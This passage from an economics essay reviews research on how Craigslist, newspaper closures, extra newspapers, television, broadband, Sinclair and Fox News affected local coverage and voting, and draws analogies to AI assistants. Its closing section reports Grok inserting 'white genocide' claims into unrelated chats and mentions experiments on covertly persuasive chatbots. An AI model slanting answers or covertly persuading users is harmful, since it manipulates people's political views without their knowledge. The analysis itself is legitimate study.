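Circulation fell by about 4% at reliant newspapers. The simplest explanation would be that people who bought the newspaper for its car and job advertisements stopped buying it. To test this, Djourelova and colleagues used surveys from 1999 to 2001 to work out which kinds of people read the news pages and which read the classifieds. The later fall in readership came entirely from the kinds of people who read the news, who tended to be better educated and better off. Subscription prices did not explain it either, since they showed no significant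 rise. (Seamans and Zhu did find a rise, using less complete data.)

Publishers therefore seem to have cut the part of the newspaper that some of their best customers were paying for. This fits the paywall research that Capozza and colleagues describe, in which click data understated demand for serious reporting.

People who stopped reading a newspaper didn't noticeably replace it with other news sources. Neither surveys nor records of visits to 100 news websites show a significant increase in the use of national newspapers, television, radio or online news. In the model *s* = *m* × *q*, both *m* and *q* fell, because fewer people read a newspaper and those who did found less about politics in it.

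The Craigslist study does not directly measure what voters knew, but other research fills part of that gap. *Research on Local News*, an overview by the advocacy group Rebuild Local News, cites a study that found that where coverage of local politics declined between 2010 and 2014, voters became less likely to know who represented them in Congress.

Turnout did not clearly change, perhaps because the readers newspapers lost were people who vote anyway. But how they voted may have changed. Split-ticket voting fell by 13% in places where newspapers relied on classified ads. Djourelova and colleagues could not see individual ballots, so they measured split-ticket voting as the gap between a county's Republican vote for president and for Congress. This misses voters who split their tickets in opposite directions and cancel each other out, but a smaller gap suggests that people were voting more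 by party.

Extreme candidates also did better. Voters in a party primary can't use party labels to tell the candidates apart, so they depend more on news coverage of where the candidates stand. Butts reports that coverage fell most before primaries, which fits this explanation. But "extreme" here means any candidate whose campaign donors place them outside the middle half of all House candidates in 2000, a definition broad enough that three-quarters of races had at least one.

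### How the estimates could mislead

The results would be wrong if Craigslist had tended to open where newspapers were already shrinking. Newmark showed little interest in profit, which makes it less likely that he sought out weak competitors. eBay, a minority shareholder, sued him for failing to maximise its returns. Craigslist reached larger and better-connected counties more than a year earlier than others, so Djourelova and colleagues control for both characteristics. Once they do, neither the size of a county's newspapers nor their circulation predicts when Craigslist arrived, and they find no decline in newspapers' staff numbers before it came.

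Something else may also have hurt newspapers with many classifieds at about the same time. Craigslist nearly tripled its number of sites between 2005 and 2008, just before a recession in which employers cut hiring and house sales collapsed. The recession would have hurt the *Gazette* more than the *Tribune* even if Craigslist had never existed, and the main equation in the 2021 version does not include a separate time trend for newspapers like the *Gazette*. But Djourelova and colleagues also analysed these newspapers on their own, comparing those that Craigslist had reached with those it had not, and again found no sign of an earlier decline.

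Other websites for job and car advertisements are harder to rule out as a cause, since they may have caught on in the same places in the same years. If so, the study's estimates of the losses from Craigslist include losses caused by other online classifieds. That would hardly change the lesson about what happens when newspapers lose revenue.

The evidence on staff and coverage holds up well, but the estimates for voting are much less certain. The seven-point rise in the chance of an extreme candidate has a standard error of three points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 13 points.

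This evidence does not show that Craigslist was the main cause of the industry's collapse. The savings that Seamans and Zhu estimate come to about $600 million a year, while advertising revenue fell by $22 billion between 2005 and 2009. Lobello reports in *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers* that Seamans said he did not believe Craigslist was leading to the death of newspapers. Peter Zollman, a classified advertising consultant quoted in Slashdot's *Did Craigslist Really Kill the Newspaper Industry?* (2025), calls the accusation a canard and points to well-managed Scandinavian newspapers that found ways to prosper. Djourelova and colleagues found that Craigslist reduced newspapers' staff and political coverage, but they found no effect on the number of newspapers in a county.

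### When newspapers close

Northwestern's Local News Initiative reports in *The State of Local News 2025* (2025) that more than 130 newspapers closed in a year and that almost 40% of local newspapers have disappeared in two decades. It also finds that 212 counties have no local news source, up from just over 150 in 2005.

Newspaper closures are harder to study than Craigslist's arrival because newspapers tend to fail where the local economy is failing, and a failing economy can damage public institutions on its own. Two finance studies handle this problem better than most.

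In *Financing dies in darkness?*, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) studied what local governments pay to borrow. A city might sell bonds to build a water plant, and investors demand a higher interest rate if they suspect waste or corruption. After a newspaper closed, borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On a $65 million bond over ten years, ten basis points costs taxpayers $650,000, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues estimate for the average bond issue.

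Costs rose more in places where local newspapers closed than in neighbouring counties, according to *When local newspapers close, government runs unchecked, costs increase*, from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. This comparison makes economic decline a less likely explanation. Rebuild Local News thinks it rules decline out, but the closure of a large factory, for example, can ruin one county's economy and not its neighbour's.

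Other results point to weaker scrutiny. After closures, government wages and deficits rose, and officials became more likely to sell bonds through negotiated deals, which Gao and colleagues class as costly. In their 2018 working paper, they also found a larger increase in borrowing costs, about ten basis points, for revenue bonds, which a city repays from the income of a single project and which are easier to misuse. A weak local economy could also hurt those projects, but it would not obviously raise government wages.

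Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extends the estimate to the whole country. It takes the share of each state's people who live in areas short of local news and applies an average premium of 8.6 basis points to the same share of the state's borrowing. The $1.1 billion total is best read as an order of magnitude, because places that never had much of a newspaper may not resemble places that have just lost one.

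In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) asked whether companies also behave worse after a local newspaper closes. They studied local facilities of publicly traded companies using Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties compiled by the watchdog group Good Jobs First. After a closure, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. They report that local economic conditions, the local level of fraud and the condition of the companies do not explain the increase.

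The database contains only violations that regulators caught. Reporters sometimes alert regulators, so a newspaper closure could make misconduct more common but less likely to be caught, and the true increase in violations might be larger than 1.1%. Penalties may have risen much more than violations because problems went on longer before anyone noticed them. But a few very large fines could also produce that rise, so the small increase in violations is probably the more reliable result.

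There is less direct evidence on local elected officials. According to Rebuild Local News, after the *Cincinnati Post* closed, fewer candidates ran for office, incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. All four changes are consistent with the idea that challengers need a newspaper to become known. But this was only one closure, the *Post* was the city's second newspaper, and other events in Cincinnati in those years could have produced the same pattern.

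People who lose a newspaper may also behave differently from the Craigslist readers, who mostly did not replace theirs. Jianing Li and Michael Wagner found that people who lose a newspaper also follow less mainstream national news and turn to more partisan sources, according to the Issaquah Reporter's *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (2026). They also found that those who do so are more likely to believe falsehoods spread by their own party's leaders. More partisan news was available by then than in 2005, which may explain part of the difference. People who live where newspapers fail may also have already been more partisan.

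### From lost advertisers to lost readers

Craigslist harmed political coverage by offering a better deal to advertisers whose money had helped pay for city reporting, even though it published no news and did not compete for newspapers' readers. AI assistants can do similar damage even when nobody asks them about politics. People might once have gone to a newspaper's website for a recipe, a film review or advice on buying a used car, and the advertisements beside those articles helped pay for reporting on the council. If an assistant answers instead, the newspaper loses that income, however well the assistant handles political questions.

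The Craigslist evidence also suggests that the damage takes time to appear. Job losses grew over the four years after a Craigslist site opened, so a study of newsrooms a year or two after AI answers became common would probably underestimate the damage.

The comparison is weaker on how newspapers lose money. Craigslist drew away advertisers while newspapers kept their readers, at least at first, whereas AI answers draw away readers, which then reduces advertising revenue. There is also less of that revenue to lose. Classifieds made up about a third of newspapers' income in 2000, while digital advertising, the kind that depends most directly on visits, made up about 22% in 2022 by Pew's figures. Visits also lead some people to subscribe, so the full exposure is larger, but the Craigslist results can't be used to estimate its size.

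Losing readers to AI answers also changes which cuts make sense for publishers. Newspapers lost classifieds regardless of what they printed, so managers cut what cost most and earned least. With AI answers, the number of readers lost depends on the article. If assistants mainly replace simple, widely available information, original reporting could become the safest thing for a newspaper to sell. But if they summarise exclusive investigations just as readily, newspapers will find it harder to recover the cost of investigating.

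AI assistants also differ from Craigslist in that they might tell people quite a lot about their representative, provided somebody has reported it. Craigslist helped people sell their cars but gave them no such information, so its effects on split-ticket voting and extreme candidates are not a forecast of AI's effects.

Publishers are also in a stronger position than they were in 2000, when Craigslist needed nothing from newspapers and had no reason to pay them. AI companies need newspapers' articles, at least for recent local events, so a publisher can try to withhold them or charge for them.

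## New newspapers, television and broadband: when competition informs citizens

Unlike Craigslist, AI assistants answer questions about politics, so it also makes sense to compare them with earlier additions to what people could read or watch, such as new newspapers, television stations and broadband. A county's first newspaper probably left voters better informed, but later additions often did not.

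### The first newspaper in an American county

In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2008) tracked every general English-language daily newspaper in the United States from 1869 to 2004. They found more than a thousand cases in which a county's only daily opened or closed. They compared the change in turnout in these counties with the change in the same year elsewhere in the state. They concentrated on the period before 1929, when newspapers were by far the most important source of political news.

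A county's first newspaper raised the share of eligible voters who read at least one newspaper by 25 percentage points and presidential turnout by 1.0 point. If only the new readers responded, their likelihood of voting rose by 1.0 / 0.25, or 4 points. The 1.0-point increase is about eight times the turnout lost on an average rainy election day.

Gentzkow and colleagues argue that their estimate of newspapers' effect on turnout is more likely to be too low than too high, because newspapers open mainly where the population is growing, and newcomers vote less than long-standing residents. Turnout was drifting down in the years before a newspaper opened, then jumped in the period when it arrived, which suggests that newspapers weren't just opening where people were becoming more interested in politics. The researchers also found no rise in turnout from trade, legal and financial newspapers,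 which open for similar commercial reasons but carry little politics. The difference between the two kinds of newspaper is significant only at the 10% level, so the timing is the stronger evidence.

Second and third newspapers had much less effect than the first. They added fewer readers, partly because some of their buyers already read the first one, and their effects on turnout were not consistently different from zero. Having both a Republican and a Democratic newspaper made no measurable difference either. In the model *s* = *m* × *q*, the first newspaper matters most because it raises *m* by giving many people a newspaper to read for the first time.

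Broadcasting later took over part of this role. The estimated effect of a newspaper on presidential turnout fell from 0.8 percentage points before radio to almost exactly zero in the television era. The effect on congressional turnout seems to have lasted, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. This pattern would make sense if people learned about the president from television but still relied on newspapers for news about their House member.

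### A further newspaper in France

In *Lessons from new evidence on the consequences of increased media competition* (2017), Cagé describes the results of her study of 287 local daily newspapers in France between 1944 and 2014. Most départements, the French equivalent of counties, already had a newspaper, so she studied the effect of adding another by comparing départements where a newspaper entered with similar ones where none did.

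The existing newspapers lost nearly 20% of their circulation and about 40% of their revenue, and they employed between 19% and 35% fewer journalists. Total circulation in the département rose only slightly. The total number of journalists there did not rise, and some of those who left the old newspaper went to work for the new one, so roughly the same reporters were producing more newspapers and often covering the same events twice.

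Cagé also measured the content of newspapers printed from 2005 to 2012. An additional competitor was associated with 25% to 32% less hard news (news of public affairs) in each newspaper. Turnout at mayoral elections fell by about 0.3 percentage points for each additional newspaper. The content results cover only eight years, so they rest on fewer openings and closures than the turnout results, but the two are consistent.

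### How both findings can be right

The American result mostly concerns going from no newspaper to one, while the French result concerns adding a newspaper where at least one already exists, a distinction Cagé also draws. These changes can have opposite effects because a newsroom is a fixed cost. A town that can pay for 60 reporters may get one newsroom of 60 or two of 30, and the two smaller newsrooms will both send someone to the same council meeting.

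The invented figures below put this into the model.

| Town | Readers (*m*) | Chance of seeing the council news (*q*) | Informed (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No newspaper | 0% | – | 0% |
| One newspaper | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Two newspapers, readers with similar tastes | 52% | 34% | 17.7% |
| Two newspapers, readers with varied tastes | 65% | 36% | 23.4% |

In the third town, almost everyone who wants a newspaper already has one. The new title takes readers from the old one, both newsrooms shrink, and fewer people are informed than before. In the fourth town, the new title attracts people whom the old one didn't suit, and these extra readers outweigh the thinner coverage.

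Cagé's own theory makes the same prediction. To test it, she measured how likely two random residents of a département were to belong to different socio-economic groups. In the draft *Media Competition, Information Provision and Political Participation* (2014), she estimated that another newspaper lowered turnout by 0.6 percentage points where residents were alike, twice the average effect. According to the abstract of the published version (2019), another newspaper had little impact where residents were more varied.

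Italy is a counterexample. In *Meet the Press*, Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio (2014) studied medium and large Italian cities from 1993 to 2010 and found that new newspapers raised turnout in municipal elections and made city governments more efficient, even in cities that already had a newspaper. Cagé points out that total readership per head also rose in Italy, so these cities may resemble the fourth town in the table, but she has not tested this.

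Two differences may explain why second newspapers lowered turnout in France but not in the United States. American towns were growing fast before 1929, so a second newspaper could find new readers without taking them all from the first. The elections also differed. Voters can learn about a presidential race from many sources, but they may find very little about a race for mayor when the local newsroom is smaller.

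### Television and what it replaced

Television reached American cities at different times, partly by accident. The federal regulator stopped issuing licences in September 1948 because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with each other's signals, and resumed only in April 1952. A city that already had a licence could therefore get television years before a similar city that had narrowly missed getting one.

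Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used this delay to compare rural counties within reach of an early city station with similar rural counties within reach of a late one. After television arrived, turnout in midterm congressional elections fell by about 2 percentage points a decade. In presidential years, the estimated fall was 0.7 points a decade and could be due to chance.

The result does not depend on big cities. Gentzkow divided counties into thirds by population, income, education and three other characteristics, and television's estimated effect was negative in all 18 groups and significant in 17. His estimate that television explains about half of the decline in off-year turnout since the 1950s is rougher, because it depends on how long the yearly fall continued, which he says he cannot determine from his data.

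Turnout probably fell because people gave up newspapers and radio for television, which carried less political news. In a 1952 election survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates, especially those for Congress. Off-year turnout also fell more where a television market was split among many congressional districts, a problem Balles and colleagues also describe. Gentzkow and colleagues later calculated how much of the fall in turnout the decline in newspaper reading could explain. Television reduced the share of people who got campaign news from a newspaper by 11.4 points, and reading one made people 4 points more likely to vote. Multiplying 11.4 by 0.04 gives about half a point of turnout, which is a quarter of the total fall. Less radio listening and other changes must explain the rest.

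*Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2020) shows that people who kept their newspaper also lost something. A local newspaper of the 1940s bundled local stories from its own reporters with national agency stories, sport and weather. Early television news was almost entirely national. One might expect publishers to have responded by specialising in local news, which television did not offer.

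Newspapers published fewer local stories after television arrived. Angelucci and colleagues compared mid-sized markets that got television shortly before the licence freeze with others that got it only afterwards. In the markets that got television early, newspapers' circulation fell by 3.1% and their advertising rates by 2%. In a sample of 102 newspapers, the number of stories fell by 6.6% and the number of original local stories by 10.1%, while the number of national agency stories hardly changed. In the paper's theory, a publisher makes money by selling several kinds of news together, so a free rival for one kind reduces the gain from producing any of them. Local stories probably fell most because they need a reporter, while agency copy comes with a subscription.

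The story counts come from four days a year between 1946 and 1955, so they could miss seasonal coverage, such as coverage of an autumn campaign. But changes in voting are consistent with the counts. Fewer people split their tickets where television arrived, as happened decades later where Craigslist hurt newspapers most.

A new medium can raise turnout. Gentzkow and colleagues cite research in which the spread of radio from no households to all of them raised turnout in elections for governor by 7 percentage points, and other work in which local Spanish-language television raised turnout among Hispanic residents by 5 to 10 points. Gentzkow notes that people could listen to the radio while reading a newspaper, and that radio carried more politics than television and reached rural areas where news was scarce. Spanish-language stations likewise served people whom English-language news served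 badly.

### Broadband and the people who avoid news

German broadband offers another natural experiment because it ran over telephone wires laid decades earlier for voice calls. For reasons unrelated to politics, these wires could carry a fast connection in some places but not in others. In *E-lections*, Falck, Gold and Heblich (2014) used these differences and found that internet access lowered turnout. They link the fall to people watching less television and consuming more entertainment. They found no sign that any party gained.

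Television drew Americans away from news in the 1950s, but in Germany half a century later it was the source of news that people gave up. The effect of a new medium on voters seems to depend on how much news people got from whatever it replaced. Angelucci and colleagues summarise research on British broadband with a similar finding, that turnout fell as people moved away from media that carried more news. Economists still disagree about how general this effect is.

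The availability of entertainment affects who watches the news. When a household had three channels and all of them showed news in the early evening, someone who would have preferred a comedy often watched the news anyway. Cagé cites work by the political scientist Markus Prior, who found that some viewers stopped watching the news once cable gave them an alternative. Cable also lets people who like news watch it all day.

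Suppose that 30 people in a group of 100 seek out news and 70 prefer entertainment. With three channels, 60% of the news seekers and 40% of the others can name their mayor, or 46 people in all. With 200 channels, the figures become 75% and 25%, or 40 people in all. The added choice serves each person's tastes better, but it leaves the electorate as a whole less informed and widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 50.

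Phones seem to have taken this further. Capozza and colleagues describe a study of smartphone use during the 2024 US election in which the typical participant saw election-related terms for only 21 seconds a day, and saw almost ten times as many sports and entertainment celebrities as politicians. They also point out that a printed newspaper charged one price for the whole bundle, so readers who bought it for the crossword helped pay for investigations. A website earns advertising money article by article, so it has less reason to publish an investigation that few people open.

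Assistants extend this choice, and so far mostly people interested in news use them for news. But a person who has ignored politics for three years may still have questions on the evening before an election. Assistants could narrow the gap if many of the 70 ask them such questions, but will widen it if mostly the 30 do, however good the answers are.

On the supply side, assistants look more like television in 1950 than like a county's first newspaper. They offer national news, sport and weather everywhere, so they could weaken the local newspaper's bundle as television did. An assistant would be most like a first newspaper in a community that can't easily use existing reporting, for example because it is in another language. An assistant that translates the city newspaper for recent immigrants might do for them what Spanish-language television did for its viewers.

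### What it costs to silence the press

Competition affects whether a government can suppress news it dislikes, as well as how much news citizens get. Additional newspapers are more clearly useful for preventing suppression than for increasing the amount of news. Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, model a government that cannot censor the press but can offer it money or favours. They call it capture when outlets accept such offers and stay silent.

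In the basic model, an incumbent politician is either good or bad. If she is bad, the news outlets either all obtain the same proof of it or obtain none. If they have proof, she makes each outlet a private offer in return for silence. Outlets that refuse the offer publish the story and share the revenue it brings. Voters re-elect her if they hear nothing and replace her if even one outlet publishes.

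She will buy silence when

*n* × *t* × *a* < *r*

where *n* is the number of independent outlets, *a* is the revenue from publishing the story alone, and *r* is what staying in office is worth to her. *t* is the amount she must spend to give an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit.

Suppose a story is worth $3 million to an outlet that has it exclusively, holding office is worth $10 million to the mayor, and *t* is 1. Silencing three outlets costs her 3 × $3 million, or $9 million, so she pays. Silencing four would cost $12 million, so she doesn't pay and all four publish.

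To silence four outlets, she must pay each of them $3 million, even though each would earn only $750,000 if they all published the story. Suppose she offers each outlet $800,000 and three accept. The fourth could then publish alone and earn the full $3 million, so it will refuse anything lower. Each outlet is in this position when the others stay silent, so her costs rise with the number of outlets even though the total revenue from the story stays the same.

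The value of *t* depends largely on who owns the outlet. A newspaper company with no other business is hard to reward discreetly, so *t* might be 2, and the mayor could silence only one such outlet. If the owner also has a construction firm that wants city contracts, a small favour from the mayor may be worth a lot to him. With *t* at 0.5, she could silence six. Besley and Prat give the example of Italy, where until 2003 the group that owned the carmaker FIAT controlled two of the three largest national newspapers. Limits on Asian car imports could benefit the group without anyone paying an editor.

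The model relies heavily on the assumptions that one honest outlet can inform every voter and that all outlets have the same evidence. In practice, an honest newsletter with 400 readers won't inform every voter, so a government may be able to ignore it. Outlets also have different evidence. In an extension of the model, Besley and Prat let each outlet decide how much to spend on investigating, and the government then needs to pay only those that have found something. If ten newspapers serve a city but only two employ investigative reporters, the mayor pays $6 million for silence instead of $30 million.

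This is in tension with the French findings, because splitting one newsroom of 60 into two may inform fewer people in an ordinary year but still make a cover-up harder. Cagé suggests that rival newspapers could share business operations and that governments could give news organisations a favourable non-profit status, but she does not recommend less competition.

The evidence for the model is suggestive. Under Alberto Fujimori, the head of Peru's intelligence service kept detailed records of the people he bribed, and the payments to media were about a hundred times as large as those to judges and politicians. He evidently thought the media were the bigger threat. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers held more than three-quarters of the market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere, and corruption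 was higher. Besley and Prat say that these comparisons do not establish cause. A corrupt government could easily be the reason so few newspapers survive.

Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues, in *Do Newspapers Serve the State?*, tested whether the party that ran a US state between 1869 and 1928 could shift the mix of Republican and Democratic newspapers in its own favour. They found no evidence that it could. That fits a country with many competing newspapers, although a governor could still have persuaded an editor to drop a particular story without changing the mix.

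### How many assistants are independent

The market for assistants looks fairly competitive when measured by the number of companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China all train their own large models. The number of products is much larger, but it is a poor measure of competition because many products run on another company's model. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

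A model has to search the web to answer a question about last week's council vote, and few companies maintain a large web index. Google and Microsoft run the biggest ones in the West. Smaller companies such as Brave have their own, and some AI companies are building theirs. Two assistants with different models may therefore use the same search results.

The index in turn depends on reporting. If ten assistants summarise an article by the only reporter at city hall, voters still have one source. A mayor who wants to suppress the story needs to pay only the reporter's employer, $3 million in the example above, and adding more assistants doesn't raise that price. *n* should therefore be the number of independent organisations at whichever stage between the event and the voter has the fewest. For local news, that stage will usually be the newsroom.

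Assistants could make an honest outlet more powerful, though. Besley and Prat assume that one outlet can inform everyone, which a small newsletter could never do. An assistant that searches widely could find the newsletter's report and share it with anyone who asks about the mayor. This benefit depends on assistants using small sources, and they may rely mostly on a few large ones.

Many newsrooms cover a president, so for national news the bottleneck may be the assistants themselves. In the model, their silence could be cheap to buy. A newspaper with an exclusive gains readers, but an assistant that alone gives a full answer about a minister may gain very few users, because users rarely see what a rival has left out and many pay for help with their work. That makes *a* small, though public audits that compare assistants' answers would raise it somewhat by making omissions visible.

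The companies also want a great deal from governments, including contracts, permits for data centres and lenient treatment in competition cases. They resemble FIAT more than an independent newspaper in this, and *t* is probably low. This does not show that any company has accepted such a bargain, and a company caught accepting one could lose business customers worth far more than a government contract.

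### The US order on ideological bias

Governments can make their offers publicly. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that it not favour what the order calls ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. If a model breaks these rules, the company fails to fix the problem and the agency cancels the contract as a result, the company must pay the cost of removing the model.

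This differs from capture in Besley and Prat's sense because the government was not paying anyone to hide evidence of wrongdoing. Few people would object to a requirement that models tell the truth. The order covers only what the government buys, and states that the federal government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Companies can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the instructions they give their models.

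The government is both the customer and the judge of what counts as neutral. An official who dislikes a model's answers about the president's policies could call them biased, so a company that wants the contract has a reason to avoid the dispute. Ordinary users could be affected too, because training one model for everybody is cheaper than training a separate one for federal agencies. The order alone doesn't establish that any company changed an answer for this reason, but it does show one way a government can influence companies.

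A government purchasing rule also weakens the protection that comes from having many competitors. In Besley and Prat's model, the government must bargain separately with each outlet, so every new outlet raises its costs. A purchasing rule applies to all suppliers at once, so another AI company costs the government nothing extra. Competition helps only if some companies can do without the government's business. Foreign companies might be able to, but they face pressure in their own countries. Chinese rules, for example, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Models that anyone can download and run are harder for a government to control once released, although few voters are likely to run one themselves.

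## Sinclair, Fox News and a covertly slanted chatbot: who decides the slant

Slant is a systematic tilt of news or answers towards one political side. Government pressure is one possible source, but economists have mostly studied two others. If audiences prefer news that agrees with them, a company looking for customers will tilt its news their way. Owners may also impose a slant, because they have political aims or because it saves them money. Selling the company could quickly change a slant its owner imposed, but probably not one its audience wanted.

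### Slant that audiences want

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer set out the demand explanation in a 2005 model. Their readers dislike slanted news, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. The amount of slant that suits a reader best is

slant = *k* / (*k* + *h*) × (*b* − *d*)

where *b* is what she believes, *d* is what the facts show, *k* is how much she dislikes being contradicted and *h* is how much she dislikes slant. Suppose a tax cut created no jobs, but she believes it created 10,000. If she dislikes contradiction and slant equally, she will be happiest with a newspaper that reports 5,000.

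If everyone in town shares her belief, a second newspaper will slant its stories the same way, because that is what sells. If half the town instead believes that the tax cut destroyed 10,000 jobs, the two newspapers will split the readers and slant in opposite directions. Competition lowers the price of a newspaper in this model, but it doesn't remove the slant. Only someone who reads both newspapers can work out what happened. This view of competition is less hopeful than Besley and Prat's, in which one extra honest outlet can expose a corrupt mayor.

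Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro tested the idea on US newspapers in 2010. They measured slant by comparing newspapers' language with that of members of Congress. For example, Republicans tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax", so a newspaper that often printed "death tax" counted as leaning right. Readers preferred like-minded newspapers, and newspapers matched their slant to that preference. Readers' politics explained about a fifth of the variation in slant, and the owner's identity explained far less. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) cites the study as evidence that the owner's party matters little for newspapers. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and the results may not hold for media whose audiences are less likely to notice a change in slant.

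### What changed when Sinclair bought a station

The Sinclair Broadcast Group owns roughly 100 US television stations affiliated with the four big networks. It has a reputation for conservative views and requires its stations to broadcast centrally produced segments. Viewers may not know any of this, because a station displays the logo of its network, such as NBC, rather than Sinclair's.

In September 2017, Sinclair bought the stations of a smaller company, Bonten Media. Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain compared how the news changed at these stations and at other stations in the same markets.

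After the purchase, the share of airtime that the stations gave to local politics fell by about 1.5 percentage points, from an average of 12.6% across all stations. The share for national politics rose by about three points, or a quarter. The language of the national coverage also moved to the right, by about as much as a typical station differs from the average. The stations had leaned slightly left before the sale, so Sinclair did not simply buy stations that already shared its outlook.

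Viewers hadn't asked for this change, and it certainly didn't attract many new ones. The average news programme lost about 600 of its roughly 25,000 households, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Martin and McCrain had only about three months of data after the sale, though, and viewers may take longer to leave. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households than their local rivals. Viewers may have left those stations slowly, but Sinclair may also have bought stations that already had small audiences.

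Some of the change probably had more to do with cost than with politics. Sinclair can use a segment about Washington on every station, but a story about the school board in only one city. Its new stations also increased their coverage of scandals involving President Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. They did not add crime stories, which need local reporters. Cost explains why Sinclair would replace local stories with national ones, but not why those national stories leaned right, which is more likely due to the owner's preferences.

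Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues (2024), in *Media Consolidation*, examined whether other large owners behave like Sinclair. They studied 216 acquisitions by Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray, the three largest station owners, using transcripts from more than 600 stations. Sinclair cut coverage of local places and local politicians by about 10%, Nexstar increased it by a similar amount, and Gray made no significant difference. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how an owner changes local coverage. Owners with similar economies of scale chose opposite strategies, which is hard to explain if audiences decide what stations cover.

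Viewers barely reacted in this larger study either. Martin and colleagues can rule out a fall of more than 2% to 3% in the audience of stations that Sinclair bought. They point out that an owner, whatever the motive, has more freedom to interfere with content when viewers don't respond to the changes. Most people probably watch local news for the weather, traffic and sport as well, and will put up with a few political segments they wouldn't have chosen.

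Martin and colleagues found no significant effect of Sinclair's acquisitions on what people knew about their members of Congress. Like Balles and colleagues, they did find that local television affects this knowledge. But federal rules generally allow a company to own only one of the four leading stations in a market, so most people in a city where Sinclair bought a station were watching something else, and the rules may have protected voters more than their own vigilance did.

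### Fox News and the vote

Sinclair bought local stations that were already popular, but the Fox News Channel, which Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996, had to find an audience. Its launch gave economists an unusually good opportunity to measure how slant affects votes, because cable companies added the channel at different times. Most had room for a limited number of channels, and many signed agreements late. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served and Adelphia in only 7.5%.

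In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican vote changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with Fox News and some without. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had the channel. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the others between 1988 and 1996, before the channel existed. The Senate vote shifted by a similar amount even though Fox News covered few Senate races, which suggests that the channel changed viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of George W. Bush.

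A small shift in a town's vote can reflect a large effect on the people who watch. Suppose that Fox News gains 10 new viewers for every 100 voters, and that six of the 10 would not otherwise have voted Republican. If the Republican share then rises by 0.3 points, the channel has persuaded 0.3 of those six voters, or 5%. Economists call this percentage the persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate it at 3% to 8% when they count anyone who remembers watching in the past week, and at 11% to 28% when they count only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary. The second estimate is higher because the same number of changed votes is divided by a smaller audience.

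The estimates depend on knowing which towns had Fox News, and the records were poor. Martin and Yurukoglu found that nearly 40% of the towns that DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking the channel in 2000 had it. They still found an effect with better data.

By 2008 almost every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at channel 25 than at channel 65, and the number often depended on which positions were free when a cable company added Fox News. A typical difference in position raised viewing by 2.5 minutes a week. Among people who watched more because of the channel's position, the extra minutes raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 points.

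Fox News's cable channel position did not predict how a place had voted in 1996 or how much local satellite subscribers watched the channel. This suggests that cable companies had not given it better positions in conservative towns, which would have made the result misleading. Satellite subscribers saw the same channel numbers nationwide, so if local taste were the cause, they would also have watched more in towns where Fox News had a better cable position.

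Martin and Yurukoglu then used a model of viewing and voting to estimate how much lower the Republican vote would have been without Fox News.

| Election | Estimated effect on the Republican vote |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 0.46 points |
| 2004 | 3.59 points |
| 2008 | 6.34 points |

The estimates grow because the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right. The model's results also reflect a feedback loop in which watching a conservative channel makes viewers a little more conservative, so they enjoy the channel more and watch more of it.

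The last two figures are much less certain than the first. The data cover changes of a few minutes in viewing time, and the model has to extrapolate from these to the complete removal of a channel. At a constant rate of 0.3 points for 2.5 minutes, an effect of 6.34 points would correspond to about 53 minutes a week for every voter. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects in later years were larger than he and Martin had expected. There is more support for the direction of the effect than for its size. *From viewers to voters* (Ash, Galletta and colleagues, 2024) finds that Fox News moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020 and helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

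Cable news gives some support to both explanations of slant. MSNBC had no obvious slant for its first ten years and moved left from about 2006 as a business strategy, which looks like a company following demand. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, Fox News was well to the right of the position that would have won it the most viewers. Its owner may have accepted a smaller audience in return for influence, or a devoted audience may have been worth more to the company than a larger, less loyal one.

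These cases suggest that owners can impose slant when few customers will leave over it. AI assistants look vulnerable to this because few people choose one for its political answers. But an owner's slant matters only if it changes minds, and the evidence on whether it does depends greatly on how researchers test it.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and users noticed at once. A company that wanted to influence opinion would presumably slant its chatbot less obviously, and experiments published that year suggested that it might succeed.

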